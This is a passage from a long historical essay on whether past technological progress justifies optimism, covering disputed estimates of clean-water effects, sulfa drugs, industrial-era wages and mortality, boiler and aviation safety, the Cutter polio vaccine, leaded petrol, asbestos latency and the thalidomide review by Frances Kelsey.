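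Anderson and his co-authors repeated the analysis with 25 cities, from 1900 to 1940, and added sewage treatment, aqueducts and city rules on milk. Their model allows each city its own starting level and trend, and it removes changes common to all the cities in a given year, so that an influenza epidemic is not mistaken for an effect of the filters. They also checked the earlier data and found copying errors. For Pittsburgh in 1904, for example, Cutler and Miller had entered 771 infant deaths instead of 1,771. Correcting the infant counts cut the estimated effect on infant mortality by almost two-thirds.

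In *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, Cutler and Miller (2020) accepted most of these corrections but still attributed 38 per cent of the total decline to clean water. In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, the published version of the critique, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) credited filtration with an 11 to 12 per cent cut in infant mortality and found that none of the other measures appeared to have contributed.

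| Estimated effect of filtration on | Cutler and Miller, 2005 | Cutler and Miller, corrected | Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths | −35% | −12% | −11 to −12% |
| All deaths | −15% | −12% | −1 to −3%, too small to tell from zero |

The two teams now roughly agree about infants but disagree about everyone else. Much of the remaining gap comes from choices that look trivial. Philadelphia opened its filtration plants one by one between 1902 and 1909, so researchers must choose which year to count as the start of filtered water. They must also estimate each city's population between censuses. Cutler and Miller report that using their critics' population figures shrinks their estimate for all deaths from about 12 to 8 per cent.

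A rough check favours the smaller estimate. In 1900 typhoid and diarrhoeal diseases together caused 169 deaths per 100,000 people in the 25 cities, out of 1,840 from all causes, or about 9 per cent. Filtration could have cut total deaths by 12 per cent only if it also prevented many deaths from other diseases, perhaps by sparing people an infection that left them too weak to survive pneumonia. This is possible, since deaths from pneumonia and tuberculosis also fell in Chicago after the city moved its water intake further out into Lake Michigan. But infants accounted for about a fifth of all deaths in 1900, so a 12 per cent fall in infant deaths would by itself lower the total by about 2.5 per cent. That is close to what Anderson and colleagues found, and it requires no such indirect effect.

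On this view, filtration plants contributed little to the overall decline in infant deaths. Between 1900 and 1940, infant deaths in the 25 cities fell from 383 to 80 per 100,000 inhabitants. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the rate would have fallen to 97 without any filtration plants, so the plants account for about 6 per cent of the decline.

Public works in general achieved a good deal, but a comparison that begins in 1900 misses most of the effect of sewers, which nearly every large American city already had by the early 1900s. Anderson and colleagues themselves cite work by Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin on sixty Massachusetts municipalities between 1880 and 1920, where clean water and sewers together explained about a third of the fall in deaths of children under five and nearly half of the fall in infant deaths. They also cite a study of Paris in which life expectancy in a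 neighbourhood rose by several years once it had sewers.

### A drug whose effect can be isolated

Sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for several bacterial infections, came into wide use in the United States in 1937. Their sudden arrival makes their effect on mortality easier to isolate. Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, compared deaths from infections the drugs could treat with deaths from diseases they could not, such as tuberculosis. Better food or housing should have reduced both, so an extra drop in deaths from the treatable infections after 1937 was probably due to the drugs.

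They found that by 1943 sulfa drugs had reduced deaths of mothers from pregnancy and childbirth by 24 to 36 per cent, deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32 per cent and deaths from scarlet fever by 52 to 65 per cent. These are large reductions for one group of medicines in six years. (One badly made sulfa preparation also killed more than a hundred people in 1937, which led to a new drug law.) But the drugs reduced deaths from all causes by only 2 to 3 per cent, which added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. American life expectancy had already risen by more than ten years between 1900 and the drugs' arrival. McKeown was therefore right that medicine came late to the decline in deaths, but the sulfa results show that it did matter once it came.

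White Americans benefited more from the drugs than black Americans. The difference persisted into adult life, according to *The long run economic effects medical innovation and the role of opportunities* (2026), which follows people whom the drugs had made healthier in early childhood. People gained more from that healthier start if schools and employers would accept them. Black Americans gained less education and income from it in states that discriminated against them more heavily, while white Americans' gains did not vary with this discrimination. Women of both races gained less than men.

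### What the causes imply

Sewers, pumps and filters are technologies, and industrial growth helped to pay for them, so an advocate of progress can fairly count them as benefits of technology. But city governments taxed residents and built the works, often at extraordinary expense. The gains from vaccination also came through public programmes, and in some countries through compulsion. This history gives at least as much reason to want capable public authorities as to want permissionless innovation.

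The history does not always support regulation either. In 1905 Boston limited the bacteria allowed in milk, and most large cities copied the rule. Many also required milk to come from cows that had passed a tuberculosis test. Dairy farmers resisted, and in Illinois they got the legislature to forbid towns to require the test. Anderson and colleagues found that neither rule had a measurable effect on infant deaths or on the forms of tuberculosis that people often caught from milk. Cities adopted several measures within a few years of one another, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a fall in deaths after a new rule is no better evidence that the rule worked than a fall in deaths after an invention is evidence that the invention worked.

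### Who bore the costs

Industrial workers in Britain waited decades for their share of the gains from industrialization. The economic historian Robert Allen calculates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Most of the difference went to the owners of capital as profit. Allen calls these decades "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent against 90 per cent. Other historians use different price indexes and find that wages began to rise earlier, so the length of the pause is uncertain.

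In Allen's explanation, the new machines created a demand for capital, and high profits supplied the savings to build more of them, until there was enough capital for wages to catch up. The pause in wage growth may have financed the later growth, as a defender of industrialisation could argue, but the workers whose wages stalled had not agreed to this, and many died before wages caught up.

Work was dangerous. National figures for the early mills are poor, but in the United States in 1913 accidents at work killed about 23,000 people, or 61 per 100,000 workers. By 1997 the rate was about 4 per 100,000. Injured workers and their families bore most of the loss, while the gains went to mill owners and to everyone who bought cheaper cloth. Injured workers in Britain had little prospect of compensation before an 1897 act.

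Death rates were high in towns, though it is not entirely clear how much industry was to blame. Davenport estimates that life expectancy at birth in 1838–44 was 28 years in Manchester and 27 in Liverpool. The figure for England and Wales was about 40. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argue that the 1830s and 1840s were a low point for fast-growing industrial towns. Szreter blames local politics, especially ratepayers who would not pay for decent water and housing.

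Davenport disputes this on two grounds. First, the very low life expectancies behind the claim, 25 to 26 years for Manchester and Liverpool, come from a single year's deaths in Liverpool and from only the inner parts of Manchester, so they are not comparable with later figures for the same towns. Second, death rates among young children also rose in the countryside. In Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon, 48 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday used to die before their fifth. In the surrounding district after 1838, 86 of every 1,000 did. A more virulent scarlet fever might explain this rural increase, which mills and slums cannot.

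Towns were also unhealthy before industrialisation. In the middle of the eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies born in London died within a year. A century later the rate in Liverpool, among the worst in England, was about 240. Industrialisation still caused harm by moving millions of people from healthier villages into deadlier towns.

Smoke has also harmed people outside the transaction, and still does. The World Health Organization attributes about 4.2 million early deaths in 2019 to outdoor air pollution, much of it from burning fuel. Most of the people who died lived in low- and middle-income countries, which had received less than their share of the wealth that two centuries of coal and oil produced.

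### Manchester in 1870, in 1900 and today

The verdict on all this depends heavily on when one stops counting. Davenport's table of life expectancy at birth in large English towns, which uses Szreter and Mooney's figures for the later decades, makes the point:

| | 1838–44 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| Liverpool | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| Average of seven large towns | 33 | 33 | 39 |

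An observer in 1870 would have correctly reported that, over a generation, life expectancy had risen by one year in Manchester, fallen by two in Liverpool and not changed on average. He could reasonably have concluded that industrial towns got richer without getting healthier. Thirty years later, an observer would have reported, also correctly, a gain of eight years in Manchester and six on average.

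The verdict also depends on whose losses are counted. National life expectancy in 1840 was about 40 years, but children born in Manchester at that time lived 28 years on average, so a thousand of them fell short of the national figure by 12,000 years in total. Life expectancy in the city is now about 77, so a thousand children born there today can expect to exceed the 1840 national figure by 37,000 years. Together the two groups have a surplus of 25,000 years, but none of it goes to the first thousand children.

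Manchester's mills spun cotton from the American South, where enslaved people grew most of it. The life expectancy of 23 years for non-white Americans in 1850 largely reflects how long enslaved people lived. An account of the cotton industry that covers only England omits some of its worst losses, and later gains in Manchester do not offset them.

### "Even the poorest gained in the end"

Defenders of industrialisation can reasonably reply that later generations of the poor also gained a great deal. British wages grew faster than output after 1840. In Liverpool, the worst of the large towns, deaths between the first and fifth birthdays fell from 301 per 1,000 in 1838–44 to 212 in the 1890s. Life expectancy among non-white Americans more than doubled in a century, and the gap with white Americans narrowed from 16.5 years to 8.2. Roughly three-quarters of the world's people lived in extreme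 poverty in 1820, compared with about a tenth now. No country today has a life expectancy as low as England's was in 1840.

This refutes the claim that industrialisation enriched a few at the permanent expense of everyone else. It does not show that the early victims got a fair bargain, because the poorest people of 1950 were different people from the poorest of 1850. D'Alembert's distinction between the interest of the state and that of the citizen applies here too, though the delay between loss and gain is longer. A nation can recover its losses over centuries, but a mill-hand who died at twenty did not live to benefit.

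The reply also depends on the assumption that the losses were necessary for the gains. Some probably were, if Allen is right that high profits financed the machines, but others were not. Workplaces became about fifteen times safer between 1913 and 1997 while producing far more, and a fence around a machine costs little compared with what the machine earns. Later benefits do not excuse harms that people could have avoided at little cost.

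Industrialisation harmed the first generations in industrial Manchester and benefited their descendants, but with climate change the benefits came first. People who burned coal, oil and gas over the past two centuries have already had most of the benefit, while the warming they caused, now well over 1 °C, will go on doing damage long after them, most of all in poor countries that burned little. It is too early to say that the future inhabitants of those countries, including the poorest, will have gained in the end.

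## How societies learned from accidents, and when they learned too late

The second premise of the argument from past progress is that people found the harms of new technologies and corrected them. Mostly they did so by trial and error. Some people use a new device, and a few of them get hurt. Others notice the injuries, work out the cause, and change the design or how the device is used. The improved version spreads further than the original. Because this process starts with injuries, it can't prevent the first ones, and it fails altogether if the injuries go unnoticed, investigators settle on the wrong cause, or the people who could change the design prefer not to.

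### The case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, was the best-known defender of this way of learning. Four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, he argued in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to a scientific magazine, that a society can never do anything new if it demands a guarantee of safety before each trial. The steam engine, he wrote, "would never have survived such a test".

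Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) compared anticipation, which tries to prevent harm before it happens, with resilience, which recovers from harm and learns from it. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a critical review, sets out the reasoning. Nobody can foresee all the effects of an action. Safety and danger also come in the same objects, so banning something harmful may remove a protection too. Chlorine in drinking water, for example, kills typhoid bacteria but also forms traces of chloroform, a weak carcinogen. A system also stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks, as an economy adapts because some firms fail.

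Anticipation requires a regulator to know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse, as Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety*. Resilience requires less foresight but more wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can use to deal with whatever goes wrong. Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people could predict the danger and knew what to do about it.

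He did allow exceptions. In the 1979 letter he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy supply, because he preferred to spread risks over several sources. His argument therefore supports many small, separate trials, and it weakens as a single trial gets bigger.

Wildavsky argued that since society gets safer while new hazards keep arriving, the new things must do more good than harm. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that government monitoring of public health, a form of anticipation, produced some of the improvement. He also objected that Wildavsky counted total benefits and paid little attention to who suffers the errors, and he doubted that companies' short-term interests lead them to learn as the theory requires.

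In his case for solutionism, Crawford also accepts that solving problems creates new ones, but he puts more trust in foresight. He asks whether the new problem is better to have than the old one, and whether it can be solved too. Electric light, for example, replaced open flames but started fires of its own. Insurers at first suspected arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the fires to bad wiring and appliances, and they funded a testing organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories. One cheap toaster its engineers tested caught fire within six minutes. By 1923 the organisation was labelling more than half a billion items a year.

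This correction began without a safety law, which is consistent with Wildavsky's argument. But the insurers were unusually well placed to make it. They paid for the fire damage, so they wanted to know the cause, and they could use the claims to work out where to look.

### Steam boilers

James Watt, whose improved engine powered much early industry, refused to use high-pressure steam because he thought boilers would explode. When his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and boilers did explode. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, tells the story in a 1992 article, reprinted in IEEE's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions continued, partly because nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler, and partly because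 operators overrode the safety devices to get more work done.

The worst accidents in the United States were on steamboats. The Commissioner of Patents counted 2,562 deaths in 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848, and a later historian put the deaths at 3,270. According to one popular theory, water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. After an explosion killed about sixty people near Memphis in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory, but the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and most steamboat engineers never saw it.

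Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The main drive shaft powered the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. An independent pump, which rivermen called the "doctor", solved the problem and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

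Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The law required two inspections a year but did not define what inspectors should check, and the boat's owner paid the inspector's five-dollar fee. It had no measurable effect. In the eight months before August 1852, seven more explosions killed over seven hundred people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Congress then passed a new law that required inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during this test instead of exploding. The new law also set a maximum pressure, required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and introduced licences for engineers and pilots.

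Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures for the western rivers can be totalled for three periods. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 38 | 196 |
| 1847–51 | 68 | 8.7 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 2.3 | 28 |

Before the 1852 act, the number of explosions quadrupled while the risk of an explosion per mile fell by more than three-quarters, because traffic had grown seventeenfold. Newspaper readers who thought the problem was getting worse and owners who thought boats were getting safer were both right. After the act, the risk per mile fell by about three-quarters again. Langlois and colleagues' projection of the earlier trend implies about 131 explosions in 1853–60, compared with the 47 that occurred. At the period's average of twelve deaths per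 explosion, the difference is about a thousand lives.

That number is rough, since it assumes the old trend would have continued, and better pumps, gauges and iron were spreading at the same time. But it is hard to credit either the engineers or Congress with the whole improvement. Of the two laws, only the one that required an effective test did any measurable good.

Even under the better law, the boilers of the overcrowded steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865, and more than 1,100 people died. The law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States but only 14 in Britain, where engineers and insurers had enforced higher standards for decades. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a uniform boiler code in 1915, more than a century after Watt's warnings.

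Leveson saw the same pattern in software. Her IEEE article describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose designers replaced the usual mechanical safety locks with software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the manufacturer restored hardware protection. Leveson accepted that trial and error builds engineering knowledge, but she called it very slow and wanted engineers to look for the underlying science early. She warned that when computers control dangerous systems, even a few accidents may be disastrous.

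### Commercial aviation

Aviation has the best record of learning from accidents. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague calculated how many times passengers worldwide boarded a commercial flight for each one who died in an accident or attack:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
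| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century, while the number of passengers grew enormously.

Societies learned from some accidents partly because investigators worked hard to find the cause. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near Elba and killed all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. In April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. British engineers then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. The fuselage split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because repeated stress had cracked the metal. The manufacturer's own test section had survived more than 16,000 cycles, but an earlier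 overpressure test had strengthened it, so the result was misleading. Other manufacturers learned from the published findings.

Airlines also learned from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such errors confidentially to NASA, usually without punishment, so that airlines can learn from mistakes that did not end in a crash.

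The system still fails sometimes. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Investigators found the danger quickly, and analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency accepted the risk of letting the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people.

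### The Cutter incident

On 12 April 1955 the American government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, hours after researchers announced the results of an enormous field trial. Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, but Cutter Laboratories, a California company, failed to kill all the virus in about 120,000 doses. Some 40,000 children developed a mild form of polio, more than 160 people were paralysed, and ten died. Most of those paralysed had never had the vaccine and caught the virus from children who had. Smallpox inoculators had exposed their neighbours to the same danger.

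Doctors recognised the problem quickly. Paralysis often began in the limb that had received the injection, and the early patients had all received Cutter's vaccine. On 27 April, fifteen days after licensing, the Surgeon General asked the company to withdraw it. In early May he suspended the whole programme while officials reviewed every manufacturer. Clumps of cell debris had shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde, so the new rules required better filtering. They also required more sensitive tests on larger samples, and manufacturers had to report every batch, whether it passed or failed. A new federal division with a much larger staff took over supervising vaccines. Vaccination resumed, and American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

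The Cutter incident of 1955 is among the best examples for premise 2. Abandoning the polio vaccine would have led to far more deaths than the accident did. But some of the harm was avoidable even with what people knew at the time. In 1954, Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, saw samples of Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys and warned her superiors, who did not act. Three separate laboratories had also checked the vaccine used in the field trial, but officials dropped this safeguard once the vaccine went on general sale. The trial's good results therefore came from a more carefully checked product than the one many children received.

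### How medicine accepts risk

Medicine now has a fixed procedure for taking new risks. In phase 1 of a clinical trial, researchers give a drug to a few dozen volunteers to look for dangerous effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 usually involves a few hundred patients, and phase 3 often involves thousands, some of whom receive a placebo or the existing treatment for comparison. Participants must give informed consent, which nobody sought from Jack, an enslaved man, in 1721. After a drug is approved, doctors and companies keep reporting side effects.

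Drug-testing procedures came from trial and error. Crawford points out that the American law of 1938 required companies to test drugs for safety, but that officials spent the next two decades working out how. Their 1959 guidelines called for tests on at least three species and set minimum numbers of animals. In London in 2006, researchers gave a new antibody to six healthy men within little more than an hour. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. In response, European guidelines now advise giving a risky new drug to one person first and waiting before giving it to others.

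Stopping rules are criteria, set before a trial begins, for ending it early. An independent committee checks the results while the trial is running, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive. If a drug has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5 per cent test at five points, it has about a 14 per cent chance of wrongly finding a difference at least once. Committees therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks, for example a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. They often stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would require to stop it for benefit.

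Drug trials are usually too small to find rare harms. If a side effect occurs in a share r of patients, the chance of no cases among n patients is (1 − r)^n. This drops to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, so a trial of 3,000 people with no cases rules out only risks greater than about 1 in 1,000. About three out of four trials of this size would miss a side effect that occurs in 1 patient in 10,000. Monitoring after approval is supposed to catch the rest, but it works badly when the side effect is an illness that is already common. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. A government scientist estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

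Utah is now applying a similar procedure to AI. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each one afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. By the same arithmetic, 100 patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 3 per cent, and 500 would rule out rates above 0.6 per cent. That may be enough for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild and which patients can stop using, but it would be weak evidence for a drug that can kill.

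### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, which happens when fuel burns at the wrong moment. Engines could then run at higher compression and get more power from each gallon. Midgley knew that alcohol also prevented knock, but it took much more alcohol than lead, and General Motors could patent the lead additive but not alcohol.

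Scientists knew of the danger of leaded petrol before it went on sale in February 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and in October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, wrote that exhaust would leave lead dust along busy streets. In October 1924 five workers died at a refinery in New Jersey after making the lead additive, and more than thirty others fell ill, some with hallucinations. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales.

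The Surgeon General called a conference that month. An industry representative called the lead additive a gift of God. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. An expert committee then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and in January 1926 reported no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious, chronic disease, and asked the government to fund further studies. The government did not, and sales resumed.

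For the next forty years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the lead industry. He held that some lead in the body was natural and that it did no harm below a certain level. In a sense, trial and error had worked on the hazard people could see. Manufacturers made their plants safer and fewer workers died, which made the product look safe too. The committee's study could not detect slow damage to children, because it covered grown men over a few months.

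The main challenge to Kehoe came by accident from the geochemist Clair Patterson, who kept finding contamination in his samples while measuring lead to find the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead, so the level Kehoe called normal was typical only of a polluted population. In the 1970s researchers linked fairly low levels of lead in children to lower intelligence scores.

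American regulators began to cut lead in petrol in the mid-1970s, partly because new cars needed catalytic converters to meet smog limits, and lead ruins the platinum in a converter. Between 1976 and 1980 the use of lead in petrol fell by about half, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent. The close match between the two declines was some of the best evidence of where the lead in blood had come from. The United States ended the use of leaded petrol on roads in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's warning.

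Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead, mainly from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The United Nations Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol with preventing 1.2 million early deaths a year. Both figures come from models, and the second is less certain because it extends results from a few well-studied countries to the rest of the world. The small loss per person helps to explain the delay, since no parent or teacher could have noticed a loss of 2.6 points in one child. But if everyone in a population with an average IQ of 100 lost that much, the share scoring below 70 would rise by about half, from 2.3 to 3.4 per cent.

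### Asbestos and the problem of delay

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* notes that nobody then monitored workers' health systematically, although the methods existed and further warnings followed up to the 1920s. Britain introduced dust controls in asbestos factories in 1931, but these did not cover most of the builders who later cut and fitted the material. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears several decades after exposure. Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999, and two decades later more than 2,000 people there were still dying of mesothelioma each year.

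This delay between exposure and visible harm, called latency, gives a technology time to spread. Suppose the number of people exposed to a product doubles every ten years and the disease takes thirty years to appear. By the time the first victims fall ill, the number of people exposed has grown eightfold, and even an immediate ban would come too late for many of them.

Latency also means that a quiet period is weak evidence of safety. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, by Liski and Salanié, presents an economic model of experiments that may trigger a catastrophe after an unpredictable delay, so a disaster may already be under way when nothing seems wrong. In their model, it can make sense to stop experimenting and resume later. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that past use has already triggered a disaster, and that half of such disasters would become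 apparent within ten years. After ten quiet years, the chance falls to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.80), or about 11 per cent. Waiting therefore provides some reassurance, but much less than ten years without an accident might seem to offer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design of cars, but it could not have predicted smog. When the smog became obvious decades later, whole cities already depended on cars.

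Part of the problem, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, is that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. Companies that sold leaded petrol could count their profits every year, but the people it harmed did not know they were a group of victims.

Leaded petrol, however, does not fit the first half of the dilemma well. Clark and Henderson foresaw the harm, and Henderson even foresaw that it would come to light too late, but in 1925 there was no proof. The European Environment Agency found that in many of its historical cases, adequate information about a hazard existed well before regulators acted, but they either did not receive it or were not persuaded by it. Sometimes officials treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. During Britain's epidemic of mad cow disease,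 the government kept citing the absence of evidence of danger although researchers had not yet done the relevant experiments.

The agency suggests getting partly round the dilemma by asking early whether an action would be hard to reverse, even if nobody knows what harm it might do. Chemists knew from the start that some artificial chemicals, including the gases that later damaged the ozone layer, would last for decades and spread everywhere. That was a reason for caution before anyone had identified the damage. Many long-lasting materials are harmless, so it would have been a poor reason to ban all such chemicals, but it could have justified more monitoring and a slower start.

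### When trial and error works

People learn from error most reliably when the harm is visible, appears quickly, can be traced to its cause, affects a limited number of people and is reversible. Boiler explosions and plane crashes meet most of these conditions. Leaded petrol met very few of them, although blood lead levels fell once countries stopped using it.

Some of the conditions for learning from accidents depend on institutions as much as on the technology. Flight recorders make a crash easier to explain, batch records let doctors trace a bad vaccine, and phased trials limit how many people a bad drug can hurt. Where nobody collects such information, even a fairly simple hazard can persist. *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* argues that sparse, delayed and incomplete feedback undermines collective learning in general. A regulator can improve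 the feedback by paying for monitoring, and could have done so for asbestos in 1898, but monitoring can't remove the delay when a disease takes thirty years to appear.

Even when a society can reverse an error, the harm to victims may be permanent, as it was for the children paralysed by Cutter's vaccine. Some hazards also remain after a society decides to stop using them, as asbestos does in old buildings.

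Limits on scale are the hardest to restore once a technology has outgrown them. In a 1955 essay quoted in Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that people had previously absorbed the effects of faster technology by spreading out over a larger area, but that this was ending because the effects now reached the whole Earth. After a steamboat exploded, people could still improve thousands of other boats, but they would get no second try after a permanent error that reached everyone. Even Wildavsky did not want to rely on resilience for everything. In his 1979 letter, he proposed guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they occurred.

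## Harms that regulation prevented

Any figure for the harm that a rule prevented depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. If several countries faced the same hazard and only some restricted it, as with the sedative thalidomide, the others provide a comparison. Damage to the ozone layer allows no such comparison because all countries share one atmosphere, so scientists have had to simulate what would have happened without regulation.

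### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and by 1957 was selling it without a prescription. Its main attraction was that an overdose apparently could not kill, unlike an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills. According to HowStuffWorks' *Frances Kelsey Stopped Thalidomide in Its Tracks, and Changed the FDA Forever*, some patients reported tingling in their hands and feet, but this seemed to wear off when they stopped taking the drug.

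Pregnant women took thalidomide for morning sickness. Even one tablet, between about three and five weeks after conception, could stop a baby's arms and legs from growing properly. In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked the malformations to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it that month. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of affected babies at over 10,000. More than 2,500 of them were German and only 17 American, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

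The American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had been at the agency for a month. She recalled in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* that the application was "just too positive." According to Smithsonian Magazine, she found pharmacological problems and too few clinical reports, most of which were testimonials from doctors.

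The 1938 drug law required safety tests, but a new drug went on sale automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that Kelsey declared the thalidomide application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She kept asking for more evidence while the company complained to her superiors. The company gave up in March 1962, four months after the drug's withdrawal in Germany.

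Kelsey's main worry about thalidomide was nerve damage, which British doctors had reported in December 1960. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but in the spring of 1961 she also asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, since a drug that injured an adult's nerves might injure a foetus. The company had no such evidence.

The delay protected perhaps a thousand American children, judging by Canada's experience. The same company sold thalidomide there on prescription from April 1961 to March 1962, and the drug injured more than a hundred children. The United States had nine times as many births, so a similar rate would have produced about sixty times the actual number of American cases. The West German rate would imply more than 10,000 cases, since the United States had about four times as many births, but that is probably far too high because Germans had been able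 to buy the drug for four years. Both estimates leave out many babies who died before or soon after birth.

### Rules, reviewer or luck

Like the United States, Canada required companies to file safety evidence before selling a new drug, but its officials still allowed thalidomide onto the market, so the requirement alone was not enough. But Britain had no compulsory review of new drugs, so an official there who shared Kelsey's doubts would have had no application to refuse.

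Kelsey was unusually well prepared. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, she had learned from research on malaria drugs that a mother and her unborn baby may react differently to the same drug. She had also learned, while reviewing papers for a medical journal, which doctors often put their names to weak articles. Other reviewers were easier to satisfy. The historian Cheryl Warsh told Scientific American that the company's representative used to have long lunches with FDA officials, and that "everything just kind of got passed".

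Kelsey was also lucky. Thalidomide was only her second application, so she had no backlog, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that she remembered at least one drug reaching the market because the 60-day review period ran out. A warning on the label might have settled the concern about nerve damage, but arguing about it took long enough for Lenz to discover that the drug caused birth defects. The 1938 law made it possible to keep thalidomide off the American market, but that probably would not have happened without Kelsey and some good timing.

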